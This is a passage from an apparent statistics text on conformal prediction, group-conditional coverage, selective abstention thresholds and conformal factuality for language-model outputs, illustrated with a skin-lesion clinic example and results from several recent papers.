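for every bounded function w that gives each patient a weight. Here E stands for the average, and 1{…} is 1 if the list contains the true diagnosis and 0 otherwise. If w is 1 for patients under 30 and 0 for everyone else, the condition means that coverage among the under-30s is 1 − α. If w is positive and rises with age, it means that coverage would be 1 − α in a clinic with correspondingly more old patients.

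No useful method can satisfy the condition for every w, so Gibbs and colleagues choose a family of weights, such as all weighted sums of d features. They also let the threshold vary with the patient's features and fit it by quantile regression, which applies a penalty of 1 − α for each unit the threshold is below the true diagnosis's score and α for each unit it is above. At α = 10%, the penalty per unit is nine times as large when the threshold is too low. For a single group, the total penalty is therefore smallest when about nine times as many scores lie below the threshold as above it, which is 90% coverage. With several overlapping groups, the fit aims for this ratio in all of them at once.

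Gibbs and colleagues repeat the fit for each new patient and include her in it. A randomised version of their method gives exactly 1 − α coverage in every group of the family. The method takes more computing time and, in some tests, produces larger sets. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports sets significantly larger than optimal and attributes this partly to the stronger guarantee. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to weights that depend on the diagnosis as well as the features, so one family can include groups defined by either.

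*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs less computation. It fits the thresholds once, using only the calibration cases, so it can directly replace the split method and work with any nonconformity score.

#### The cost of fitting once

Duchi analyses this cheaper approach without assuming anything about the distribution except that the cases are i.i.d. For d groups, which may overlap, he shows that with high probability the miss rate in every group G is at most α plus an error of roughly

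√(α d log n / (n P(G))),

times an unspecified constant, plus a term that matters less when the group is large. The product nP(G) is the number of calibration cases expected in the group. A group one tenth the size therefore has an error bound about three times as large, and doubling the number of groups raises the bound by about 40%. Duchi shows that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method that sets thresholds in this way can achieve a better rate for weighted coverage in general. The factor d is pessimistic for groups that don't overlap, since each threshold then depends only on its own group's cases.

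The formula gives no usable number without the constant, so Duchi's experiments are more informative for a clinic. In simulations with a 90% target, the method that needs less computation gave too little coverage, especially with fewer than about ten calibration cases per fitted feature. A correction that sets a stricter target worked well in these simulations. With 200 cases and 20 features, it would set the target at about 94.4% to get 90% coverage. Duchi has no proof that this works in general, and describes finding a reliable correction as an open problem.

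He also compared the methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, measuring coverage on slices that each contained a fifth of the test pictures. Coverage varied much more across slices with a single threshold than with either adaptive method, both of which stayed close to 90%. The method of Gibbs and colleagues was about 8,000 times slower than the other, which uses a single fit. The delay may not matter to a clinic with a few dozen patients a day, but a service that handles millions of pictures would probably choose the single fit and check its coverage on further labelled cases.

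### What a guarantee "for this patient" could mean

Suppose a new patient is under 30 and has a family history of melanoma. In the clinic's records, 1% of patients under 30 and 12% of patients with a family history had melanoma. Only three past patients were in both groups, and one of them had melanoma. Depending on which group we compare her with, the records support a probability of 1%, 12% or, very weakly, 33% that she has melanoma.

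This is the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described it in 1949 and proposed using the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* illustrates his rule with a patient named Eric. If all we know about him is that he has jaundice, our degree of belief that he has hepatitis should equal the frequency of hepatitis among patients with jaundice. The rule doesn't help the clinic, because three cases are too few for suitable statistics and neither of the larger groups contains the other.

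Coverage also depends on which group a patient is counted in. If the clinic uses one threshold, a patient with dark skin belongs to a population with 90% coverage and to a group with 45% coverage. Both figures are correct, but neither is a property of her alone. Even coverage given X = x, where x is her record, would not be a property of her alone. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, point out that a model receives only a person's record, so its probabilities can be read as averages over everyone with the same record. If the clinic adds a blood test to the record, x changes, and the probability for the same patient may change too.

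#### Frequentist and Bayesian answers

For a frequentist, a probability is a long-run frequency, so the 90% describes how often the procedure succeeds in a stated class of cases. The patient's diagnosis is already fixed, and her list either contains it or does not. A frequentist can give her a figure for each class she belongs to, and can check each figure against data if the class is large enough, but has no figure for her alone.

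For a Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief, so it can apply to one person. The Bayesian starts with a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data, and updates it with the records. This gives a probability for each diagnosis this patient might have, and the Bayesian can use these to make a list that, according to the model, has a 90% chance of including the right one. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution, and this one depends on the model.

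But the answer depends on the prior, especially where data are scarce. Of the three past patients, one had melanoma. If the prior treats every melanoma rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the updated probability is 2/5, or 40%. If the prior instead starts from the clinic's overall rate of 5% and gives it the weight of 20 earlier cases, the probability is 2/23, or about 9%. With 300 past patients and 30 melanomas, both priors would give about 10%. Starting from the clinic's overall rate also still means choosing a reference class, in this case all of the clinic's patients. *Computing Reference Classes* (2013) similarly argues that a Bayesian answer to such a question is also an answer about which reference class to use.

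*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. On this view, models construct probabilities, so there is no single true probability for the clinic to find for the patient. This removes the philosophical puzzle, but the clinic still has to decide whether to act on 1% or 12% in her case.

#### When two models disagree

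Roth and colleagues show that the arbitrariness is limited when a model makes many predictions. Suppose the clinic has two models that estimate each patient's probability of melanoma, and their estimates differ by at least 10 percentage points for 20% of patients. Splitting those patients by which model gives the higher estimate produces two groups, at least one of which contains 10% or more of all patients. In that group, the models' average estimates differ by at least 10 points, so at least one average is 5 or more points away from the group's actual melanoma rate, whatever that rate is.

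The clinic can measure the actual rate because the group is large. It then shifts the wrong model's predictions for that group so that their average matches the rate. This lowers the model's mean squared error by at least 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025. If the models still disagree as much as before, the clinic repeats the step. The squared error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. If both models start with an error of 0.1 and the clinic measures each rate exactly, it ends after at most 800 corrections. In practice, the clinic has to estimate the rates from samples. Roth and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models or the patients' records are.

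The two models end up nearly agreeing for most patients, but both may be wrong. Roth and colleagues compare two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose half of the days at random before time began, and it is certain to rain on those days and stay dry on the rest. Nobody could distinguish these worlds using only records of dates and rain, although the true probability of rain differs between them on every day. A forecaster who predicted the rainy days correctly would refute the 50% model, but until one appears, the data give no reason to reject it.

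The models will also still disagree about some patients. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey who is in the last 1%, and concede that they can say nothing about his true probability. They suggest that a panel of experts could examine such cases, or that the decision could follow the more favourable forecast when one outcome is clearly better for the person. Either option is practical only because few people are in Kasey's position.

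## Abstention and the error rate among the answers given

Instead of a list, the clinic may want a single diagnosis whenever the system is confident enough, and a referral to a dermatologist otherwise. If the system diagnoses 600 of 1,000 patients and gets 30 of them wrong, its answer rate is 60% and its selective error rate, the share of wrong diagnoses among those it gives, is 30/600, or 5%. Let A be the event that the system answers and W the event that its top diagnosis is wrong. Then

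selective error rate = P(W | A) = P(W and A) / P(A).

A supplier could limit only the numerator of the selective error rate by promising that the system will give a wrong answer in at most 5% of all cases. This is much weaker than promising that at most 5% of its answers will be wrong. A system that diagnoses 200 of 1,000 patients and gets 50 of them wrong keeps the weaker promise, although a patient who receives a diagnosis has a 25% chance of it being wrong. A system that answers for only 5% of patients keeps the weaker promise even if every answer is wrong. The clinic's manager might still want this promise because it limits the number of wrong diagnoses the clinic has to deal with in a year, but a patient who has received a diagnosis needs the selective error rate.

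A system that never answers satisfies both guarantees, so the answer rate must be reported alongside the error rate. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single score misleads. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those answers right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model does better on wrong answers per question asked (0.05% against 8%) but worse on right answers per question asked (4.95% against 72%). Neither score shows which model is better at selecting when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

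### Lists with one diagnosis

The clinic already has a method that produces lists with 90% coverage, so it may be tempted to give a diagnosis whenever the list has exactly one entry. The 90% doesn't carry over to those diagnoses. Here is one way that 1,000 patients could turn out:

| | Patients | Misses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with one diagnosis | 400 | 80 | 80% |
| All other lists | 600 | 20 | 96.7% |
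| All lists | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

One in five of the single diagnoses is wrong, even though the coverage guarantee holds exactly. The error rate could be as high as one in four, because a marginal guarantee allows all 100 misses to fall among the 400 single-diagnosis lists, just as it allows them to fall in one group of patients.

Even a model that is not confident can produce a short list. If the model gives 0.46 to an ordinary mole and 0.06 to each of the other nine diagnoses, only the mole reaches the 0.14 threshold for the clinic's list. If those probabilities are correct, that single listed diagnosis is wrong 54% of the time.

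In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) conclude that coverage is the wrong target for a system that returns one answer or none. The clinic can still use the length of the list to decide when to answer, but it has to measure the error rate of that rule directly.

### How to certify a threshold

The usual rule for abstaining compares a confidence score, such as the model's probability for its top diagnosis, with a threshold. To certify a threshold that keeps the selective error rate at or below α, the clinic can proceed as follows:

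1. Write down K candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration cases.
2. For each candidate, count the n calibration cases that score at or above it and the e cases among them in which the top diagnosis is wrong.
3. Find the error rate b at which e or fewer errors in n cases would have a probability of only δ/K, by solving P(Binomial(n, b) ≤ e) = δ/K.
4. Use the lowest threshold for which b is at most α. If there is none, the clinic can't promise this target.

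Statisticians call b the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. Suppose the clinic wants at most 5% errors with δ = 10%, and that 500 of its 999 calibration cases score at least 0.80, with 15 errors among them, an observed error rate of 3%. If 0.80 was the only candidate threshold, b is about 4.2% and the threshold passes. If it was one of 20, the allowed probability falls from 10% to 0.5%, b rises to about 5.6% and the threshold fails. The clinic then needs a stricter threshold. If 400 cases score at least 0.87, with 8 errors among them, b is about 4.6% and the clinic can certify 0.87.

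The division by K is necessary because the clinic chooses a threshold based on the test results. Tested at 10%, each threshold with a true error rate above 5% would have up to a 10% chance of passing by luck, and there could be up to 20 such thresholds. Testing each at 0.5% keeps the chance that any of them passes by luck at 10% or less, regardless of how the results for different thresholds depend on each other.

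Dong and Shinnou prove that the procedure works. At a fixed threshold, each case is referred, answered correctly, or answered wrongly. Given that n cases were answered, the number of wrong answers follows a binomial distribution whose rate is the true selective error rate. This step of the proof needs independent cases, but Dong and Shinnou list only exchangeability as their assumption. The algorithm printed in their paper also departs from their theorem by leaving out the division by K and taking its thresholds from the calibration scores, so the proof doesn't cover a program that follows the printed steps.

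Only answered cases count towards n, so a strict promise requires many calibration cases. Even with no errors, the clinic needs 45 answered calibration cases to promise a 5% error rate at δ = 10%, the same minimum as for 95% coverage. If it tries 20 thresholds, it needs 104. This method can't certify an error rate of zero. Some learners provably never err when they answer, but those proofs require much stronger assumptions.

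#### Geifman and El-Yaniv's search

Any calibration score could be the best threshold, but dividing δ by thousands of candidates would loosen the upper bounds on the error rate. The algorithm that Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2017 tests far fewer. It sorts the calibration cases by confidence and computes the upper bound for the threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm next tests a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining range; otherwise, it tests a higher one. With 25,000 cases, the search ends after 15 steps, so it divides δ by 15 instead of 25,000.

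The proof sketch treats the threshold at each step as fixed in advance, although the search chooses it using the same cases. Fixing the list of candidate thresholds in advance avoids this problem.

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 25,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to find the threshold and as many again to test it. They set δ at 0.1%. With a target error rate of 2%, the network ResNet-50 answered 59.35% of the test pictures and got 1.89% of those wrong. These figures use top-5 error, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five best guesses. When only the best guess counted, the network answered 25.9% of the pictures at the 2% target and 65.0% at a 10% target.

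The bound is valid for any confidence score, but the answer rate depends heavily on which score is used. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the network's highest output probability with a measure of how much its output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. At a 60% answer rate on ImageNet, the network's best guess was wrong in 10% of the answers selected by highest probability and in over 20% of those selected by the variation measure.

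#### Thresholds as hypothesis tests

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) tries to reject, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that its error rate is above α. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the error rate were exactly α. For the clinic's threshold of 0.80, it is the probability of at most 15 errors in 500 cases at an error rate of 5%, which is about 2%. As before, the threshold passes if tested alone, where the cutoff is 10%, but fails as one of 20, where the cutoff is 0.5%.

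Fixed-sequence testing is a less conservative correction. The clinic tests its thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The first bad threshold in the sequence passes with probability at most δ, and the clinic tests later ones only if it passes, so the probability of certifying any bad threshold is at most δ. If every candidate above 0.80 passes too, the clinic can use 0.80 after all and answer for half of its patients instead of 40%.

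The clinic has to fix the order of the thresholds before it sees the data, and the search can end at the first one tested. The strictest thresholds accept too few cases to pass, even with a low error rate. In an ImageNet experiment with a 15% target, Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore dropped every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 of their 5,000 calibration pictures. With δ at 10%, two errors among the first 25 would still have stopped the search. Their remedy is to start at several points in the sequence and divide δ among them.

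The same framework can control several error rates at once, so the clinic can combine abstention with lists. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this with a set of small pictures in ten classes. Their system declined pictures that looked unlike the calibration data and returned prediction sets for the rest. They limited the share of ordinary pictures it declined to 5% and the share of returned sets that missed the correct class to 1%. The second limit covers only the cases in which the system answers, a guarantee that one-entry lists don't provide.

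### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the coverage guarantee from misses to other losses. A loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad an output is, such as the share of a patient's lesions that the system overlooks. The method limits the average loss, provided that the loss never falls as the operator loosens the threshold.

"Wrong and answered" is such a loss. It equals 1 if the system gives a wrong diagnosis and 0 if the diagnosis is right or the system abstains. Lowering the confidence threshold can add wrong answers but never remove one. With e wrong answers among n calibration cases, the clinic takes the lowest threshold for which

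(e + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

For n = 999 and α = 5%, this allows 49 wrong answers. As in the coverage proof, the extra 1 counts the new patient as an error. If the clinic knew her diagnosis, it could choose the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all 1,000 patients is at most 5%. Any of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one, so her expected loss at that threshold would be at most 5%. The clinic's actual threshold is at least as high because the clinic counts her as an error, and a higher threshold can't increase her loss.

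Unlike Learn then Test, the resulting guarantee requires only exchangeable cases and holds on average over calibration sets, with no δ to limit the chance of an unlucky set.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to the selective error rate, because that rate can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered. If the system answers 100 patients with 10 errors and a lower threshold adds 50 correct answers, the error rate falls from 10% to 6.7%. The last step of the proof then fails, because a stricter threshold may have a higher error rate.

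Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that a threshold rule can exceed its target selective error rate even with what looks like the usual correction. The rule gives each wrong answer a loss of 1 − α, each right answer a loss of −α and each abstention a loss of 0, so the average loss is at most zero exactly when the selective error rate is at most α. It then chooses the loosest threshold at which the number of errors plus one is at most α times the number of answers. For a distribution they constructed, with 25 calibration cases and a 20% target, they enumerated every possible outcome and found a selective error rate of 20.8%.

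An excess of 0.8 points in an artificial example is small, but it is enough to refute a guarantee. Wang and colleagues' own method starts with a stricter threshold, certified by a margin on separate data, and then uses the calibration cases to loosen it by a limited amount. The selective error rate is then at most α on average over calibration sets, if the certificate for the starting threshold is correct. On a set of commonsense questions with a 20% target, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 67.3% of the questions at the starting threshold and 77.5% after the adjustment. Its error rate was still 7.8%, far below the target. In 51 of 60 comparisons, thresholds from Learn then Test gave a higher answer rate than Wang and colleagues' method, so the older approach still looks like the better default.

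### The least a system must abstain

Some targets are out of reach at a given answer rate, whatever the method. Let μ be the base error rate, the share of wrong answers if the system answers everything, and let p be the answer rate. If the selective error rate is at most α, the wrong answers that the system gives make up at most αp of all cases. The cases it declines make up 1 − p, and at worst all of them would have been errors. Together these must account for every error, so

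μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

The clinic's classifier has a base error rate of 18%. To bring its selective error rate down to 5%, the system must refer at least 0.13/0.95, or 13.7%, of patients. In the best case, it would refer 137 of 1,000 patients, all of whom it would have misdiagnosed, leaving 43 errors among the other 863, or 5%. The system can refer this few only if its confidence score ranks wrong answers below right ones. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the error rate stays at 18% however many patients the system refers, and it can meet the target only by never answering.

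Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proposes first computing the abstention floor, the smallest share of cases a model must decline to meet a target error rate among its answers. In one test, models had to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, had a base error rate (μ) of 24%. To meet a target (α) of 10%, it must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) = 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of the texts. For a 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42%, the floor is 35.6%. A more accurate model can lower the floor, but more calibration data or a tighter statistical bound would not help. If outputs earn partial credit and the loss never exceeds some M below 1, each declined case removes less error, and the floor rises to (μ − α)/(M − α), where μ is now the average loss.

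#### How many thresholds Kotte could certify

Kotte then tested how often certification succeeds. The guarantee limits the selective error rate with probability at least 1 − δ, not on average as the paper's title suggests, and Kotte tests thresholds in a fixed sequence, as in Learn then Test. The experiments combined six open models, eight data sets, up to six confidence scores and four targets from 5% to 20%, giving 716 configurations. With δ = 10%, Kotte could certify a threshold in only 51, 72 or 80 of them, depending on the bound, or 11.2% at best. The weakest bound doesn't account for how much the losses vary, and the strongest uses a betting argument that adapts to the data as it goes.

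On the main split of the data, none of the certified thresholds exceeded its target on the test cases. Over five splits, the strongest bound produced one violation in 409 certified configurations, although δ = 10% would have allowed about 40.

Success depended mostly on the task. Extracting data fields into a fixed format had a base error rate of 3%, and Kotte could certify it almost always. The other tasks were much harder, even when Kotte relaxed the target to 40%:

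| Task | Average base error rate | Minimum abstention at a 10% target | Configurations certified at a 40% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 46% | 40.0% | 28% |
| Answering factual questions | 62% | 57.8% | 13% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 42% | 35.6% | 19% |
| Extracting data fields | 3% | 0% | nearly all |

The difficulty comes partly from the confidence scores, although Kotte attributes it to the base error rate rather than to the bound or the score. A floor of 40% would still let a system answer 60% of the cases if its score could pick out the right ones, but the scores in these experiments mostly could not. On the three harder tasks, scores based on the model's own output probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one between 49% and 62% of the time, where 50% is chance. Agreement among ten sampled answers did better, at up to 82% on factual questions. A team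 that fails to certify a target should therefore check its confidence score as well as its base error rate.

The floor applies to new data too, and most of the thresholds that Kotte moved from one data set to another broke their targets.

### Abstention and differences between groups

A limit on the selective error rate is an average over everyone who gets an answer, so it can hide the same kind of gap as marginal coverage. Abstention can also make an existing gap wider. Suppose the classifier misdiagnoses 16% of the clinic's 900 patients with light skin and 36% of its 100 patients with dark skin. The clinic then sets one threshold for everybody, with these results:

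| | Error rate before abstention | Patients diagnosed | Errors | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 patients with light skin | 16% | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| 100 patients with dark skin | 36% | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| All patients | 18% | 640 | 32 | 5% |

The system meets the 5% target, but the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 32. For patients with light skin, low confidence is a good indicator of error, so referring those cases removes most of the mistakes. For patients with dark skin, the confidence score is almost unrelated to whether the diagnosis is right, so referring 60 of them barely changes the error rate. If the model were most confident in its wrong diagnoses, the threshold would remove mainly correct ones and the error rate would rise.

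The clinic can certify a threshold for each group separately, but it can't then expect equal answer rates. The abstention floor applies within each group, and for a 5% error target it is 11.6% for patients with light skin and 32.6% for those with dark skin. Even with a perfect confidence score, the system must refer about a third of the patients with dark skin, so part of the inequality moves from wrong diagnoses to extra referrals.

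In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of group guarantees. Their groups were easy, medium and hard questions from a school science test. The target error rate was 10%, with δ = 5%. The method sets a threshold for each group and divides δ among all the groups. A question that fails its group's threshold can still pass a general one, which the method calibrates on the questions left over.

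With one threshold for all questions, the model Qwen3-4B answered 84.9% of them, with an average error rate of 7.0%. With group guarantees, it answered 47.8% and the error rate fell to 1.8%. The share of questions answered also fell for Llama-3.1-8B, from 69.5% to 47.5%, and for Gemma-3-4B, from 29.4% to 8.4%. Qwen3-4B's 1.8% error rate was well below the 10% target, which suggests that many of the withheld answers would have been acceptable. A less cautious method might therefore achieve the same guarantee while answering more questions.

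Separate thresholds did better when the mix of questions changed. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal shares of the three groups and tested on a mix in which half the questions were hard. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, while with separate thresholds it never did for either model. They defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the error rate still exceeded 10% in 31% to 39% of trials across the three models with a single threshold, and in 2% to 7% with separate thresholds.

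The single threshold also failed more often than it should have when the mix stayed the same, in 11% of trials for Qwen3-4B. Salem and colleagues say this is because the small calibration set makes the Clopper–Pearson bound loose, but a loose upper bound would make failures rarer. Two other causes seem more likely. They chose the most lenient of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried, and they measured errors on only about 500 answered test questions, so chance could push some measured error rates over 10%.

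### Training a model to abstain

The methods so far leave the model unchanged and add a threshold outside it. Developers can also train a language model to say that it doesn't know. In one such method, TruthRL, the model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. Training produces a model with a single answer rate, while a threshold can be moved to give different rates. To compare error rates, Zhang and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that the thresholded model answered the same share of questions as the trained one.

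They tested three training methods on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The confidence score for the threshold came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. They applied the threshold both to the original model and to a version trained only to answer more accurately, with no reward for abstaining. These are the average selective error rates:

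| Training method | Model trained to abstain | Original model with a threshold | Accuracy-trained model with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Only TruthRL beat a threshold on the original model, and it did so by answering more questions correctly. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline. The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. When the comparison model was also trained for accuracy, the threshold had a slightly lower error rate than TruthRL on average, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL. The result varied by model. The threshold led by about 5 points on Qwen3-8B, which reasons step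 by step before answering, but trailed by an average of 0.3 points on the other two models.

Training to abstain also gives the operator little control. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with a higher and a lower reward for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings the answer rate moved by less than 5 points. An operator can still certify such a model with one labelled sample and one binomial bound, without correcting for several thresholds. But the operator has to accept whatever error rate the bound gives, and getting a lower one requires retraining the model. With a threshold outside the model, the operator sets the error rate first and uses the calibration cases to find out how many questions the system can answer.

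## What counts as correct when the output is text

So far, checking an answer has meant comparing it with a known label. Suppose the clinic's system instead writes a paragraph about each photograph, with a likely diagnosis, the reasons for it and a date for the next check-up. Nobody can list every possible paragraph, so the system can't score them all and keep the best, as it did with the ten diagnoses. A paragraph can be right about the diagnosis and wrong about the check-up. Two correct paragraphs rarely use the same words, so a person or a program has to judge each one.

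Even one-word answers can need a judge. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) give the example of a request to name a European capital, where "London" and "Paris" are equally good replies. In their tests, they counted a short reply as correct if it contained enough of the reference answer's words, and had a language model rate longer replies from 1 to 10. A different rule would have counted different replies as errors, so the guarantee applies only to errors as the chosen rule defines them.

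Long answers are also much harder to get entirely right. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, all 20 are true only 67% of the time. A guarantee for text therefore has to specify whether it limits the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain any false claims.

### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, limit the share of answers that contain a false claim by deleting the claims the model is least sure of, a method they call conformal factuality. They count an answer as correct if a reference text entails it, meaning that the answer must be true if the reference is. If the reference gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace as Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, then "Kentucky" is correct, and so is the vaguer "the United States".

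This turns a single answer into a prediction set. The answer "Kentucky" stands for the set of all more specific statements that would make it true, and it is correct exactly when the reference is in that set. A vaguer answer stands for a larger set, so removing details from an answer has the same effect as adding diagnoses to the clinic's list. The procedure has six steps:

1. Have the model answer n calibration questions, and split each answer into separate claims.
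2. Give each claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto's best score came from sampling five more answers to the same question and checking how many of them supported the claim.
3. Have a judge mark each claim as true or false according to the reference.
4. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim. If the answer has no false claims, record minus infinity.
5. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before.
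6. For a new question, keep only the claims that score above q and merge them into a text.

Suppose one calibration answer claims that Lincoln was the 16th president (score 0.95), that he led the country through the Civil War (0.83) and that he was born in Idaho (0.40). Only the last claim is false, so the recorded score is 0.40. Eight other answers bring the calibration set to nine. Two of them have no false claims, and the other six have recorded scores of 0.15, 0.22, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.81. For an 80% target, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth smallest of the nine scores is 0.62. The system then answers a question about Marie Curie with three claims:

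| Claim | Score | True? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| She was born in 1867 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| She died in 1935 | 0.57 | No (1934) | No |

The filter removes the false date of death but also the true date of birth. If the model had given the false date a score of 0.70, the filter would have kept it, and the answer would have counted toward the 20% error rate that the target allows.

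A filtered answer contains a false claim only if its highest-scoring false claim scores above q. If the questions are exchangeable, the chance of this is at most 20%, by the same ranking argument as for the clinic's lists. Mohri and Hashimoto also keep claims that score exactly q, so their guarantee holds only if there are no ties. Counts out of five often tie, so Mohri and Hashimoto break the ties with a second score and a little random noise.

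The guarantee applies to the list of claims rather than the finished text. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 split the answers into claims and merge the remaining ones, and the proof assumes that merging neither adds nor drops a claim. They suggest showing users the claims next to the merged text so they can check the merge.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, with 50 questions from each of three data sets. Fewer than a third of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised the share to about 80% but removed about half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose from 78% to 93%, and the filter removed about a quarter of the claims. To test the guarantee, they split each set of 50 at random 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and measuring on the other. The average matched the target, but results varied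 across splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, as expected with only 25 calibration answers.

They also describe a weaker guarantee, under which at least a set share of the claims in an answer, such as 70%, must be true. This let them keep only slightly more of each answer.

### Sampling until a set contains an acceptable answer

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, keep the answers whole and return several of them. Their system samples answers one at a time and discards any that the model gives too low a probability or that are too similar to one already in the set. It stops when its confidence in the set is high enough or after 20 samples. They choose the thresholds for probability, similarity and confidence with Learn then Test. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the returned set then contains an acceptable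 answer for at least a share 1 − α of questions.

If each sample independently had the same chance p of being acceptable, the number of samples needed to get at least one acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − α would be log(α)/log(1 − p), rounded up. With p = 30% and α = 5%, that is nine samples. But questions differ in difficulty, and for some the model may never produce an acceptable answer.

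Suppose that for 12% of questions, none of the 20 samples is acceptable. No choice of thresholds can then bring the miss rate below 12%. If the operator asks for a 5% miss rate, the method will almost always find no setting it can certify and will return nothing. The operator can accept a weaker target, allow more samples or use a better model. The clinic didn't have this problem because a list of all ten diagnoses always contains the true one, whereas no finite set of texts is certain to contain an acceptable answer.

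Even when the guarantee holds, the user receives several answers without knowing which one is acceptable. Three versions of an X-ray report, one of which is probably right, may save a radiologist some writing, but the radiologist must still make the diagnosis. Quach and colleagues therefore also calibrate a threshold for selecting individual sentences, so that all the selected sentences are correct with a chosen probability. This guarantee is close to conformal factuality, and the system can likewise satisfy it by selecting nothing.

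Their proof needs independent questions. They point out that this excludes conversations, in which each prompt depends on what came before.

### Empty answers

Conformal factuality can meet almost any target because it counts an empty answer as correct. An answer with no claims has no false ones, so every reference entails it. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof depends on this convention, which ensures that a high enough threshold makes any answer correct. In one of their examples, the filter removed every claim about a Colombian high jumper, and the system returned a suggestion to try a search engine, which the method counts as correct.

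Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a similar convention for whole answers. Their system samples several replies, counts how many agree, and abstains if too few do. Abstaining never counts as an error. They set the threshold with conformal risk control, so their guarantee is the weaker of the two compared in the section on abstention. They acknowledge that agreement can't reveal an error when the model is fully confident in a wrong answer.

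*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how much empty answers can contribute to a high success rate. Rehman and Yeh applied conformal factuality to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up passages and writes its answer from them. In their version, the model reads what it has found and decides whether to search again, up to three searches in total. It then writes an answer and splits it into claims. A claim's score is high if some retrieved passage closely resembles both the claim and the query used to find that passage.

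Let N be the event that at least one claim remains after filtering, and S the event that the sources support every remaining claim. Then

P(S) = 1 − P(N) + P(N) × P(S | N).

The first part, 1 − P(N), is the share of empty answers. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The last two columns follow from the first two:

| Target | Non-empty answers | Fully supported, among non-empty answers | Counted as successes | Fully supported and non-empty, among all questions |
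|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| 80% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 82.6% | 61.9% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 84.5% | 92.1% | 43.4% |
| 95% | 17.2% | 89.1% | 98.1% | 15.4% |

At the 95% target, the system "succeeds" on about 98% of questions. But out of 1,000 users, about 830 would get no answer, 150 would get a fully supported one, and 20 would get one with at least one unsupported claim. Without the filter, about 650 would have received a fully supported answer, so the filter removes most of the good answers as well as most of the bad ones.

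Among users who get an answer, the error rate is 11%, more than twice the 5% that the target seems to allow. The guarantee still holds because it doesn't limit the selective error rate, which is the error rate among non-empty answers. An operator who wants to limit that rate has to certify it directly, with the methods described earlier.

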